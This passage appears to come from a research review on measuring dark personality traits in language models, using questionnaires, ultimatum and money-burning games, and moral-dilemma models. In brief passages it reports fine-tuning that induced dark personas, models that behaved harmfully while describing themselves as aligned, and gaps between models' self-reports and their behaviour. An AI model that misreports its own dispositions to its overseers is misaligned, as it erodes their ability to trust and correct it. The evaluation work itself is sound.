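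Shao and colleagues also made stable answers more likely by asking each question in a new conversation, so no answer could influence another. Tosato and colleagues asked the questions one after another, in 250 random orders, at a temperature of zero. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, the standard deviation of the answers to individual questions was above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Larger models were more consistent, although this may be partly because their scores were close to the end of the scale and had less room to vary.

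A trait score varies less than a single answer because it averages several items. If nine answers each have a standard deviation of 0.3 and vary independently, their average has a standard deviation of 0.3/√9, or 0.1. If they all move together, it stays at 0.3. Either way, question order is unlikely to explain the rise of more than a point that Lulla and colleagues produced by fine-tuning. But question order could easily produce differences as small as the specific effects of 0.04 and 0.05 that they found for psychopathy and Machiavellianism. Experiments on separate dark traits should therefore vary the order or ask each question in a new conversation.

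Asking models to reason before answering generally made their answers less consistent, apparently because they produced different justifications on different runs. Showing models their earlier answers made the largest ones more consistent but smaller ones much less consistent. Rewriting the items to suit a language model had little effect on consistency.

Tosato and colleagues also compared the usual Assistant with four personas: an antisocial person, a person with schizophrenia, a Buddhist monk and a teacher. The antisocial and schizophrenic personas scored higher on the dark traits and neuroticism. In the abstract, they also say that misaligned personas varied significantly more than the Assistant, and in the discussion they suggest that inconsistency could be a sign of misalignment. But in their detailed results, they report a significant increase only for the schizophrenic persona. This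 supports the claim only weakly, because schizophrenia doesn't make a character malicious, and the antisocial persona is closest to psychopathy.

Other studies differ on how stable the answers are. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) reports that models' scores changed a lot on retesting and with small changes to the input. In *Stable Personas* (2026), personas' questionnaire scores barely changed between the sixth and eighteenth turns of a conversation, but observers' ratings of the most intense personas fell by 2.7 to 4 points, depending on the prompt format. A persona may therefore keep describing itself in the same way after its behaviour has become milder, in which case its questionnaire scores would be misleading.

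### Telling the explanations apart

A strong common factor in models' dark scores could come from a dark disposition, a willingness to look bad or a habit of agreeing with statements. The factor may also be unstable, in which case it should disappear when researchers repeat the test. Adding a few other kinds of item would help distinguish these explanations.

| Source of the pattern | Ordinary and reversed dark items, before reverse-scoring | Additional evidence |
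|---|---|---|
| Dark disposition | Move in opposite directions | Admissions of harmless faults, such as shyness, hardly change |
| Willingness to look bad | Move in opposite directions | Admissions of harmless faults rise too |
| Habit of agreeing | Move in the same direction | Agreement with neutral statements also rises |
| No stable factor | No consistent pattern | The correlations change with new runs or a new question order |

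The additional items would also be useful in induction experiments. After training a model on Machiavellian statements, researchers could ask it whether it is shy, forgets birthdays or sings out of tune, which are faults a schemer has no particular reason to have. If the model reported these faults as readily as cruelty, the training would probably have taught it to describe itself unfavourably, and its higher sadism and psychopathy scores would be poor evidence of a dark factor.

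## Moral choices and economic games

Economic games avoid some of the problems with questionnaires, because players divide money instead of describing themselves. A spiteful persona and a merely selfish one might agree with the same unpleasant statements, but they should choose differently when they have to pay to harm someone.

In the experiments so far, models prompted to be dark became greedier. They didn't become much more willing to pay for revenge, whereas people high in D are more willing to. In a study of moral dilemmas, four dark personas, including a sadist, gave much the same answers.

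### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, one player (the proposer) suggests how to split a sum of money, and the other (the responder) accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything.

Suppose the sum is €40 and the proposer suggests an 80:20 split, keeping €32 and offering €8. A purely selfish responder accepts, because €8 is better than nothing. A spiteful responder may give up the €8 to deny the proposer €32. By the earlier formula for spite (her own payoff minus *w* times the other player's), accepting is worth 8 − 32*w* and rejecting is worth 0, so she rejects when *w* is greater than 1/4.

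A responder may also reject the offer because she wants to punish greed, so one rejection doesn't prove spite. Researchers could separate the two motives by having a computer pick the split at random. Someone who only wants to punish greedy proposers would then have no reason to reject it, but a spiteful responder still would, because she values the other player's loss more than her own share.

The proposer's choice is much weaker evidence of spite. If responders always accept an even split and accept the 80:20 split 81% of the time, a selfish proposer expects €20 from the first and .81 × 32 = €25.92 from the second, so he proposes 80:20. A spiteful proposer does the same, partly because the other player gets less. Selfishness and spite therefore lead to the same behaviour in this role, even if they are completely separate traits.

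### How people play

Hilbig and Thielmann (2025) ran ten studies with eight games and 10,474 participants, who also answered questionnaires on D and the Dark Tetrad. The choices were hypothetical. In the €40 ultimatum game, about 81% of proposers chose an even split over an 80:20 one, and about 81% of responders accepted the 80:20 offer.

With each additional standard deviation of D, proposers' odds of offering an even split roughly halved (odds ratio .51), and responders' odds of accepting the unfair split fell by about 60% (odds ratio .40). A responder with an 81% chance of accepting would have about a 63% chance if she were one standard deviation higher in D.

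Responders high in D were more likely to give up the €8, although a purely selfish person would take it. This fits the part of D's definition that covers deliberately causing harm, and suggests that the dark core in people includes some spite as well as greed.

Earlier research was less consistent. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020) combined 770 studies of personality in six common games and found weak or inconsistent links between individual dark traits and choices in the ultimatum game. One likely reason is that greed and vengefulness pull a responder in opposite directions, so their effects can cancel out.

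Hilbig and Thielmann also used a game that removes this conflict. In the "uncostly retaliation game", the proposer keeps €30 of the €40 and the responder gets €10 whatever she does. She can destroy some or all of the proposer's €30. Leaving it alone is worth 10 − 30*w* to her and destroying it all is worth 10, so she prefers to destroy it if *w* is above zero. In one study, 71% of participants left the money alone and 16% destroyed €20 of it, which left both players with €10. In another, they had to destroy all of it or nothing, so anyone who retaliated went further than equality required. Retaliating in this game comes close to the broad definition of spite, although the responder still has a grievance.

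The games did little to separate the dark traits in people. Hilbig and Thielmann tested each of the four Dark Tetrad traits in each of the ten studies, and after they controlled for D, the trait still predicted antisocial choices in only four of the 40 tests. Three of these involved Machiavellianism. The fourth was a small effect of sadism in the uncostly retaliation game, where a separate sadism trait would be most likely to show up, but one result out of 40 could easily be chance. The comparison also favoured D because they measured it with 70 items and each trait with seven, and a longer questionnaire is usually more precise and leaves less for a shorter one to explain. They did not include a separate spite scale.

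### Models with five levels of D

Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026), in *When artificial minds negotiate*, gave the same €40 game to 17 open models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families, with 1 to 20 billion parameters. The prompt explained D as the extent to which a person puts their own utility above other people's, then assigned the model a level from 1 to 5. The level 1 character rarely harms others and puts fairness first. The level 5 character ruthlessly pursues his own interests and may even get satisfaction from other people's suffering. Each model played each role 1,000 times per level at each of two temperatures. Including runs without a persona, the models made more than 400,000 choices.

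The table shows results averaged across the models. The level 2 acceptance rate is calculated from the published average and the other four levels.

| Level of D in the prompt | Proposed an even split | Accepted an 80:20 offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 69% |
| 2 | 77% | 78% |
| 3 | 42% | 92% |
| 4 | 18% | 86% |
| 5 | 17% | 75% |

As proposers, the models exaggerated the human pattern. Ferraz and colleagues divided the human participants into five groups by D score, and even splits fell from 90% in the lowest group to 34% in the highest. All 17 models proposed fewer even splits at higher levels of D, though for some the effect was tiny.

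In the responder role, people's acceptance rate fell by 76 percentage points between the lowest and highest groups, whereas the models' rate was slightly higher at level 5 than at level 1. The similar overall rates, 80% for the models and 81% for people, are a coincidence, because the models' runs were spread evenly over the five levels and people's D scores were not.

Ferraz and colleagues argue that personality prompts change behaviour when a situation is ambiguous but have less effect when the payoffs are explicit. They also see a gap between the models' choices and the justifications they were required to give. As the level of D rose from 1 to 5, the share of justifications mentioning "fairness" fell from 89% to 9%, while the share mentioning "gain" rose from 30% to 73%. The same shift appeared in both roles, even though acceptance changed little overall.

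But accepting €8 is consistent with selfish language. The prompt mostly describes a selfish character, and a selfish character would take the money. The models did not also portray him as vengeful, although people high in D tend to be. This is modest evidence against a single dark persona, because if selfishness and spite were linked in these models, a prompt for ruthless selfishness should have made them reject far more offers.

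Acceptance fell from 92% at level 3 to 75% at level 5. Ferraz and colleagues suggest that safety training may make models resist extremely selfish roles. Or some models may have become spiteful at level 5, the only level whose description mentions enjoying other people's suffering. That can't fully explain the drop, which began at level 4.

### A prompt that reversed the human pattern

Ferraz and colleagues expected darker responders to accept more unfair offers. They claim in their introduction that people behave this way, but their own analysis of the human data shows the opposite. The mistake carried over into a follow-up experiment, in which they gave five of the models stronger prompts. These prompts described the darkest responder as seeing no value in costly punishment and considering €8 objectively better than nothing, and the least dark one as feeling compelled to respond to unfair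 treatment even at a cost.

The models followed these instructions. The average correlation between D and acceptance went from −.29 with the original prompts to +.46 with the stronger ones, compared with −.31 in people. The stronger prompts had told the models to do the opposite of what people do, which would explain why they became more sensitive to D and less like people, a result Ferraz and colleagues treat as a paradox. The experiment shows that a model can play a dark character who isn't spiteful, at least when the prompt rules spite out.

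The original figure of −.29 is also close to the human one, though this is not visible in the averages for all 17 models. Responders varied widely from model to model. Five models accepted every offer at every level of D, while an uncensored version of Llama 2 accepted only 20% of offers. In Qwen 2.5, acceptance fell sharply as D rose, with a correlation of −.69. Differences between models accounted for 42% of the variance in responders' choices. The level of D accounted for only 4%, compared with 37% for proposers. The pooled responder results therefore describe few of the individual models well.

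Ferraz and colleagues also ran a smaller test with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1. Both models always proposed an even split at levels 1 and 2 of D and never did so at levels 3 to 5. GPT-5.1 accepted every unfair offer, while GPT-4.1's acceptance changed erratically with the level. As on TRAIT, a slight preference can decide every choice, so these abrupt changes don't show that the underlying preference changed abruptly.

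Offers of different sizes would be more informative. If spite is the only reason for rejecting, a responder who rejects €8 but accepts €12 has a *w* between .25 (8/32) and .43 (12/28). An offer of €0 would also help. If a model accepts it as readily as €8, its choices may not depend on the payoffs, as seems to have happened with a steered model in Berg and Lulla's message game.

### Separating consequences from norms

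Answers to moral dilemmas can also come from different motives. In a traditional dilemma, a person has to decide whether to kill one person to save five. She may say yes because she wants to save the most lives, because she has no objection to killing, or because she prefers doing something to doing nothing. When Lulla and colleagues fine-tuned models on dark traits, the models endorsed more harm even when it served no greater good, which is hard to attribute to concern for saving lives.

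The CNI model separates these motives with dilemmas that vary in two ways. The benefits of acting may be larger or smaller than the costs, and a moral norm may forbid the action or require it. From the pattern of answers, researchers estimate three numbers between 0 and 1:

- ***C*, sensitivity to consequences:** the probability that the person chooses whichever option has the better overall outcome.
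- ***N*, sensitivity to norms:** the probability that the person follows the norm, if consequences have not settled the matter.
- ***I*, general preference for inaction:** the probability that the person does nothing, if neither consequences nor norms have settled it.

Suppose two people both have *C* = .2 and *I* = .5, but one has *N* = .5 and the other has *N* = 0. If the norm forbids an action that would do more good than harm, the probability of acting is *C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*). This is .2 + (.8 × .5 × .5) = .4 for the first person and .2 + (.8 × 1 × .5) = .6 for the second. The table gives the results for all four kinds of dilemma.

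| Moral norm | Overall effect of acting | Acts if *N* = .5 | Acts if *N* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids the action | More good than harm | 40% | 60% |
| Forbids the action | More harm than good | 20% | 40% |
| Requires the action | More good than harm | 80% | 60% |
| Requires the action | More harm than good | 60% | 40% |

Traditional dilemmas are like the first row, so a person with no regard for norms looks more concerned with the greater good than the other person, even though both care equally about consequences. The other rows show that this impression is wrong.

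PsyPost's *New scientific findings provide a deeper understanding of how psychopathic traits influence moral decisions* describes a study in which people with more psychopathic traits seemed more utilitarian on traditional dilemmas. Analysis with the CNI model showed that they were less sensitive to norms and, for most psychopathic traits, more inclined to act.

Sadism may have a different profile. In *Associations of aversive dark traits and affiliative light traits with moral dilemma*, it was the only individual Dark Tetrad trait that predicted people's judgments. More sadistic people were less sensitive to norms but more sensitive to consequences. Someone who enjoys others' suffering has no obvious reason to care more about the best overall outcome, so this result needs replication before anyone uses it to identify sadism.

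### Four dark personas with one pattern of answers

Wubuli and colleagues (2026, *Ethics & Behavior*) used the CNI model to compare 404 people in China with 2,092 responses from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek. They prompted the models to play someone high in each trait of the Dark Tetrad or of the "Light Triad", which consists of humanism, faith in humanity and Kantianism (treating people as ends in themselves). According to Beautiful Minds' *What AI Gets Wrong When It Plays a Personality*, a newsletter article by one of the Light Triad scale's creators, the models got the direction of the effects right, with dark personas less sensitive to norms and light personas more sensitive.

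The dark personas (Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism) all produced basically the same pattern, with sensitivity to norms close to zero. People's scores were less extreme. Among them, Machiavellianism and sadism were the dark traits most clearly associated with lower sensitivity to norms, and faith in humanity was associated with a greater willingness to act.

This is the most direct evidence that a model can play a sadist and a psychopath as the same character. It is somewhat surprising because the prompts explained how the traits differ, and detailed descriptions had been enough for GPT-5.2 to keep the Dark Triad traits apart. Wubuli and colleagues' result suggests that explaining the traits doesn't always work, at least for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek.

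The test may also have hidden differences between the personas. *N* can't fall below zero, so personas that disregard norms to different degrees could all score at the bottom of the range. *C* and *I* have more room to vary, but Beautiful Minds doesn't give the figures for them. More importantly, standard CNI dilemmas don't vary the circumstances that distinguish one dark motive from another. A Machiavellian's choice would depend on whether he'd get caught, and a sadist's on whether he could watch the harm. If a dilemma mentions neither, both personas may reasonably give the same answer.

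*When AI “possesses” personality* (Jiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found less uniform effects with a different set of traits. The study compared 4,832 observations from GPT-4 and the Chinese model ERNIE 4.0 with answers from 370 people. Both good and evil personas changed the models' moral judgments, but good traits played a larger role in the agreement between models and people. Of these, conscientiousness and integrity had the most influence. This suggests the models didn't treat all good characters alike, but it doesn't show that they can distinguish a sadist from a psychopath.

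Models also differ before anyone gives them a dark persona. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports on a benchmark of 100 ethical dilemmas in which Claude Opus 4.7 complied with 24% of requests that would break a moral rule. Grok 4.2 carried out requests that other models refused. Telling the models to reason from moral rules had a stronger effect than telling them to reason from consequences. Dilemmas therefore need a baseline for each model, as questionnaires do.

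### Choices that isolate spite and sadism

The clearest test of spite is money burning, in which people can pay to destroy someone else's money. If it costs a player €1 to destroy €5 belonging to a stranger, a selfish player keeps the €1, and a spiteful one pays if *w* is greater than 1/5. Unlike the responder in the ultimatum game, the player has no unfair offer to punish. Researchers must also ensure that the stranger isn't richer than the player, who might otherwise be trying to reduce inequality.

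A test of sadism should measure how much work someone will do to see another person suffer. For example, a participant might have to count letters in a meaningless text before he can blast a stranger with loud noise. The stranger has done nothing to him, and he earns nothing by hurting her. A callous participant wouldn't mind her discomfort but has no reason to do tedious work to cause it.

Varying what the victim knows would help separate sadism from spite. A sadist gains nothing from destroying money if the victim never learns it existed, whereas a spiteful person may be satisfied that the victim has less. The table shows what characters with only one of these motives should do.

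| Choice | Callous and selfish | Spiteful | Sadistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject €8 of €40 | No | Yes, if *w* > 1/4 | Only if the proposer's disappointment is worth more than €8 |
| Pay €1 to destroy €5 that the victim never knew about | No | Yes, if *w* > 1/5 | No |
| Do tedious work to hurt a stranger and watch | No | Perhaps | Yes |

The first column covers only part of psychopathy, because an impulsive psychopath might reject the €8 in a fit of temper.

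Moral dilemmas can also include pointless harm. In *Dark versus Light Personality Types and Moral Choice*, Dickinson (2023) gave more than 2,400 people six versions of the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from one track to another. In two versions, the same number of people would die either way, so pulling the lever made the participant responsible for the deaths without saving any lives. In another two, the second track was empty, so not pulling the lever let people die for no reason. Dickinson predicted that sadistic people would be more likely to make these choices, and found that dark traits generally went with more immoral choices. But the task detects pointless harm better than sadism, because pulling an imaginary lever takes no effort and a careless participant might do it without enjoying the result.

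Tagliabue and colleagues' experiment with deletion buttons and Lulla and colleagues' message game closely resemble these tests, but neither let a model pay to harm someone or work for the chance to watch the harm.

Money-burning and effort tasks would be easy to adapt for personas, but a model loses nothing when its character gives up €1, so the choice shows what the model predicts such a character would do. Researchers could make the sacrifice less abstract by requiring a long counting task and recording how much of it the model completes before stopping. They could then induce spite, sadism and psychopathy one at a time and lay out the results like the trait-by-scale table, with a column for each choice. If the sadistic and spiteful characters paid equally often to destroy money the victim never knew about, the model would be playing a general villain, even if each character gave a different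 reason.

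## What a single "evil" dimension would mean for the scales

Lulla and colleagues found that training a model on any one dark trait raised all its dark scores by similar amounts. If further experiments confirm this pattern, the scales will still detect that a model has changed, but someone who uses only one of them will no longer be able to assume that it measures the trait it is named after.

### A high sadism score after training

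Suppose a company fine-tunes a chatbot on transcripts from an aggressive debt-collection firm, and the chatbot's score on the SSIS, the ten-item sadism scale, rises from 1.4 to 3.2 out of 5. The company wants to know whether the chatbot will now look for chances to make customers suffer.

The answer depends on how often other kinds of persona get the same score. Suppose the company initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the training made the chatbot sadistic and a 90% chance that it only made it callous. If 90% of sadistic personas score above 3 but only 20% of callous ones do, a score above 3 multiplies the odds of sadism by 4.5, which raises the probability from 10% to 33%. If 85% of callous personas score above 3 instead, the probability rises only to 10.5%.

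In the first case, the company can treat sadism as a serious possibility, test for it directly and search the transcripts for collectors who seemed to enjoy their work. In the second case, the company can conclude only that the chatbot describes itself more darkly than before and that the training data need a closer look. It can't tell which trait the chatbot picked up or rule out sadism.

Neither result shows that the chatbot enjoys anything. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) treats validity as an argument about what scores mean, and says researchers must justify applying human attributes to a model. It proposes looking for a "computational analog" of a trait, which keeps the trait's role in the theory but allows for differences between brains and computers. For sadism, the analog could be a tendency to choose actions because they make someone suffer. Researchers can test for this tendency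 without deciding whether the model has feelings.

A specific effect also does not show that the chatbot will act sadistically. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) treats convergent, discriminant and predictive validity as separate hypotheses about a model's answers, and a test can pass one and fail another. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores correlated with each other much as they do in people (.47 between sexism and racism). But models with higher sexism scores tended to write less sexist reference letters, and models with higher racism scores showed less racial bias when recommending neighbourhoods.

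Jung and colleagues suggest that direct questions about sensitive opinions trigger safety guardrails that ordinary requests don't. A questionnaire item about the thrill of hurting people is at least as direct, so a low sadism score would be poor evidence that the chatbot is harmless.

### Three explanations for a shared rise

If the chatbot's other dark scores rise as well, it may have a single malicious disposition, like an extreme version of D. Its cruel, spiteful and reckless behaviour should then rise and fall together. The company could monitor the chatbot with one scale, and retraining that removed its cruelty should also remove its spite.

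Alternatively, the chatbot may have several dispositions that the questionnaires don't distinguish. Retraining might make it less callous and lower all its scores, so the company would think it had solved the problem even though the chatbot was just as willing to hurt people for the sake of it.

Alternatively, the scales may measure only how bad the persona is meant to look. A chatbot that has learned to sound like a tough debt collector may agree with cruel statements because they suit the part, but treat customers no worse than before. Retraining could then lower its scores without changing how it treats customers.

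Models also blur distinctions between scales that have nothing to do with evil, so overlap among dark scales is weaker evidence of a malicious disposition. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them answer work questionnaires. They tested discriminant validity with HTMT, a ratio that compares correlations between items on different scales with correlations between items on the same scale. A ratio of .85 or more suggests that two scales are not distinct. The models failed this test on an average of 67% of pairs of subscales, compared with 33% for the employees.

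Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suggest that a model may reduce a detailed persona to one quality, such as "hardworking", and answer every question accordingly. It could do the same with "cruel". They also suggest that models may reuse an answer when questions are worded similarly. They haven't tested either idea, and their models answered all the questions in one go, which may have made the answers more uniform.

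Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* and found that one component explained 47.1% of the variation in scores. Models high on this component were more likely to agree with statements about inner experience and less likely to agree with socially desirable ones. Both tendencies would raise sadism scores, because a statement about enjoying someone's pain describes a feeling and is highly undesirable. A chatbot could therefore score higher on sadism partly because training made it more likely to claim feelings of any kind.

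This would affect spite less, because many items on the Spitefulness Scale describe acts. However, Plisiecki and colleagues studied differences between models without induced personas. Ratings of the items' content also explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were linked to the component.

Kratzke and colleagues found that giving a model a religious persona lowered its Dark Triad scores more consistently than giving it an age or a gender. The model may have answered as it thought a religious person should. It may instead have inferred a kinder character and would have behaved more kindly too, but questionnaire scores can't show whether it would.

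A general impression of badness doesn't explain everything, though. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that training on example answers weakened the effect of steering a model towards impoliteness but not towards evil. Steering towards evil became less effective only after developers trained the model on preferences between answers. Rudeness and evil both make a persona look bad, so if the model represented only badness, the same training should have weakened both. This suggests that one kind of retraining may remove a chatbot's nasty tone but leave more harmful traits in place, though it doesn't show that spite and sadism are separate.

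### One total score or three

If the scales all rise together, the simplest response is to add them. A total takes fewer items to measure, since the D16 has 16 items while the Spitefulness Scale, the SSIS and the LSRP have 53 between them. A total is also more reliable than the difference between two scales. If each of the three scales has a reliability of .80 and correlates .70 with the others, their total has a reliability of .92. The difference between the sadism and psychopathy scores has a reliability of only (.80 − .70)/(1 − .70) = .33, so two thirds of its variation is error.

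Reliability is a weaker argument with models than with people, because researchers can give a model the same questionnaire hundreds of times and average out much of the random error. A reliable score can also be useless. A person's star sign never changes, but *Quantifying AI Psychology* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives star signs as an example of a dimension that fails to predict behaviour.

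For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests, and gave them to 25 models 30 times each. The answers formed five factors with internal consistencies of at least .93. But when 151 people rated the models' replies to ordinary requests, their ratings correlated only .09 on average with the models' self-reports. The ratings of caution were fairly reliable, yet they correlated −.14 with the models' self-reported caution.

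The better argument for a total score is that it can serve as a warning sign. A company that never meant to make its chatbot darker has reason to investigate an increase in any of the traits. In Lulla and colleagues' experiment, models with higher Dark Triad scores also endorsed more harm that served no greater good. A low total is much weaker evidence that a model is safe, because Weckauff and colleagues found models that behaved harmfully but described themselves as aligned.

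The main objection is that a callous model and one that seeks suffering can get the same total score. Two versions of the debt-collection chatbot could differ in this way and still score the same.

| Version | Spite | Sadism | Psychopathy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Version A might ignore a customer's distress to collect a debt, while version B might keep the customer on the phone because she is crying. Rewarding the chatbot for satisfied customers could make version A behave well, since it has nothing to gain by upsetting them. Version B would still have a motive to hurt people whenever it could keep the reward. CLR is worried about this difference between indifference and malice.

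Reporting only the total is defensible if the scales always rise together completely, because these two profiles would then never appear. Adding up three nearly identical numbers loses almost nothing, whereas reporting them separately makes one finding look like three. But this doesn't make the two kinds of chatbot equally dangerous, and it assumes that the scales would separate them if they existed. GPT-5.2 also kept the Dark Triad traits apart when it received detailed descriptions, so uneven profiles are at least possible.

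Researchers could reasonably use the total for screening under a modest name like "dark self-description" rather than "evil". They should still publish the answers to individual items so that others can recalculate the subscales if evidence for them improves.

### What a subscale has to predict

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists five kinds of evidence for what a score means: the content of the items, how respondents arrive at their answers, the internal structure of the test, its relationships with other variables and the consequences of using it. If the dark scales all rise together, that counts against their internal structure. A sadism subscale could still be worth keeping if it predicted behaviour that the total score did not.

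Suppose researchers measure how often various models prolong someone's distress when the models have nothing to gain. The total score correlates .50 with this behaviour and .90 with the sadism score. If the sadism score correlates .45 with the behaviour, its overlap with the total is enough to produce that correlation (.90 × .50), even though the sadism score may look valid. Adding it to the total as a predictor leaves the explained variance at 25%. If the correlation is .55 instead, the two scores together explain about 30%, so the sadism score adds some information.

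An 80% chance of detecting an improvement that small would require roughly 100 independent models or personas, and most studies so far have far fewer. The subscales may also fail the test, since the separate dark traits improved on D in only four of 40 comparisons when Hilbig and Thielmann had people play games.

The behaviours should be specific to each trait. Berg and Lulla cite research on people that links Machiavellianism to calculated manipulation, narcissism to exploiting others for self-promotion, and psychopathy to coldness and violent revenge. By the same logic, a spite scale should most improve predictions of harm that also leaves the model worse off, and a sadism scale should most improve predictions of harm the model can watch. If the sadism scale improved every prediction equally, it would probably just be a better measure of general darkness.

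Researchers can't assume that findings from people carry over to models. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted a prediction equation to their models' answers and tested it on real employees, and on average it did worse than guessing the mean (*R*² = −.14, compared with .28 for an equation fitted to human answers). Even if sadism scores predict online trolling in people, they may not predict anything about a chatbot.

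A sadism scale could also appear to predict a chatbot's behaviour just because the chatbot and the model judging it have learned the same stereotype of a villain, so human ratings or counts of actual choices would be safer. In Contreras's study, models' descriptions of how responsive they were correlated .53 with ratings by other language models but only .18 with ratings by people. The evidence for this difference is modest, because it comes from 25 models and one of five factors.

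### Choosing between equally bad statements

Better questions might separate the traits where the current scales don't. For example, researchers could ask a persona which of two equally bad statements describes it better, such as "I would lose money to ruin a rival" and "I like to watch people cry". On an ordinary questionnaire, a villain can agree strongly with both.

Suppose a persona's agreement with each statement depends on its general wickedness *g* and on a specific motive:

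sadism statement = *a* × *g* + sadism

spite statement = *b* × *g* + spite

A persona's preference for the sadism statement over the spite statement is (*a* − *b*) × *g* + sadism − spite, where *g* is the persona's wickedness and *a* and *b* measure how strongly it affects the sadism and spite statements, respectively. If *a* = *b*, *g* cancels out, leaving only the difference between the sadism and spite motives.

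Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tried this approach with the Big Five. They paired statements about different traits that were almost equally desirable, then gave nine models 50 personas and told them either to answer honestly or to make a good impression. The instruction to make a good impression significantly changed scores for all 45 combinations of model and trait with ordinary ratings, but for only four with matched pairs.

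The paired format recovered the personas' intended traits somewhat less accurately, although Okada and colleagues note that it collected half as many answers. They did not test dark traits, for which it may be harder to match statements on desirability. People might rate nearly every statement about cruelty as extremely undesirable, which would hide differences in how bad the statements are. Two statements can also be equally undesirable but differ in how strongly they relate to the common core.

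Forced choices also create a scoring problem. Suppose a test has 30 pairs, with 10 for each combination of spite, sadism and psychopathy, and every choice gives one trait a point. Every respondent then gets 30 points in total. Someone low on all three traits and someone high on all three would both average 10 points per trait if neither preferred one motive over the others. Instead of counting points, Okada and colleagues use a statistical model to estimate how strongly each statement applies. But if *g* cancels out of every pair, no scoring method can recover it, so researchers would still need an ordinary total to tell these two respondents apart.

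### Setting one motive against another

A single question can also offer a different reward for each motive. For example, a character might choose between receiving €10, secretly making a rival lose €100, or watching a stranger struggle through a humiliating task. A callous, selfish character should take the money, a spiteful one should make the rival lose money, and a sadistic one should watch the stranger. A harmless character can also answer this question sensibly, which it couldn't do if it had to choose between two wicked statements.

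The drawback is that the right answer for each character is fairly obvious. A model told to play a sadist could choose correctly from the word's definition, even if it would behave no differently in a long conversation from a model playing a psychopath. Real characters can also have several motives, and the answer would change with the size of the rewards. Researchers would need many versions of the question and some evidence that the answers predict behaviour in the economic games and effort tasks.

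A scale could also detect a persona that exaggerates its wickedness by including dark statements that contradict each other. One might describe other people's pain as thrilling and another describe it as too boring to notice. A sadist should agree with only the first and a callous person with only the second, while a persona trying to look as bad as possible might agree with both.

Clinical questionnaires have long included checks for exaggeration, and *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) adapted several of them to language models' judgments about their own performance. Measures of over-reporting and under-reporting were almost unrelated (*r* = −.10), so a low score for under-reporting doesn't rule out over-reporting. But nobody has shown that these checks work for dark personas, and a model that can describe sadists accurately could give exaggerated answers that are still consistent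 with each other.

### Comparing personas that are equally bad

Researchers can also leave the scales as they are and compare spiteful, sadistic and psychopathic personas of equal overall badness. If the sadistic personas score higher on the sadism scale than the other personas do, general badness can't explain the difference.

The measure of badness must come from outside the questionnaires. If researchers match the personas on their total scores, a persona that scores higher on sadism must score lower on at least one other trait, which would make the traits look like alternatives even if they normally occur together. Human judges could instead read the personas' conversations and rate how bad each character seems, without seeing the scores.

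Matching personas on how bad people judge them to be may still produce an artificial comparison. If people consider sadism worse than callousness, matching will pair a mild sadist with an extremely callous psychopath. The scales might easily separate the two but fail to distinguish cruelty from callousness in a chatbot where both increased together during training.
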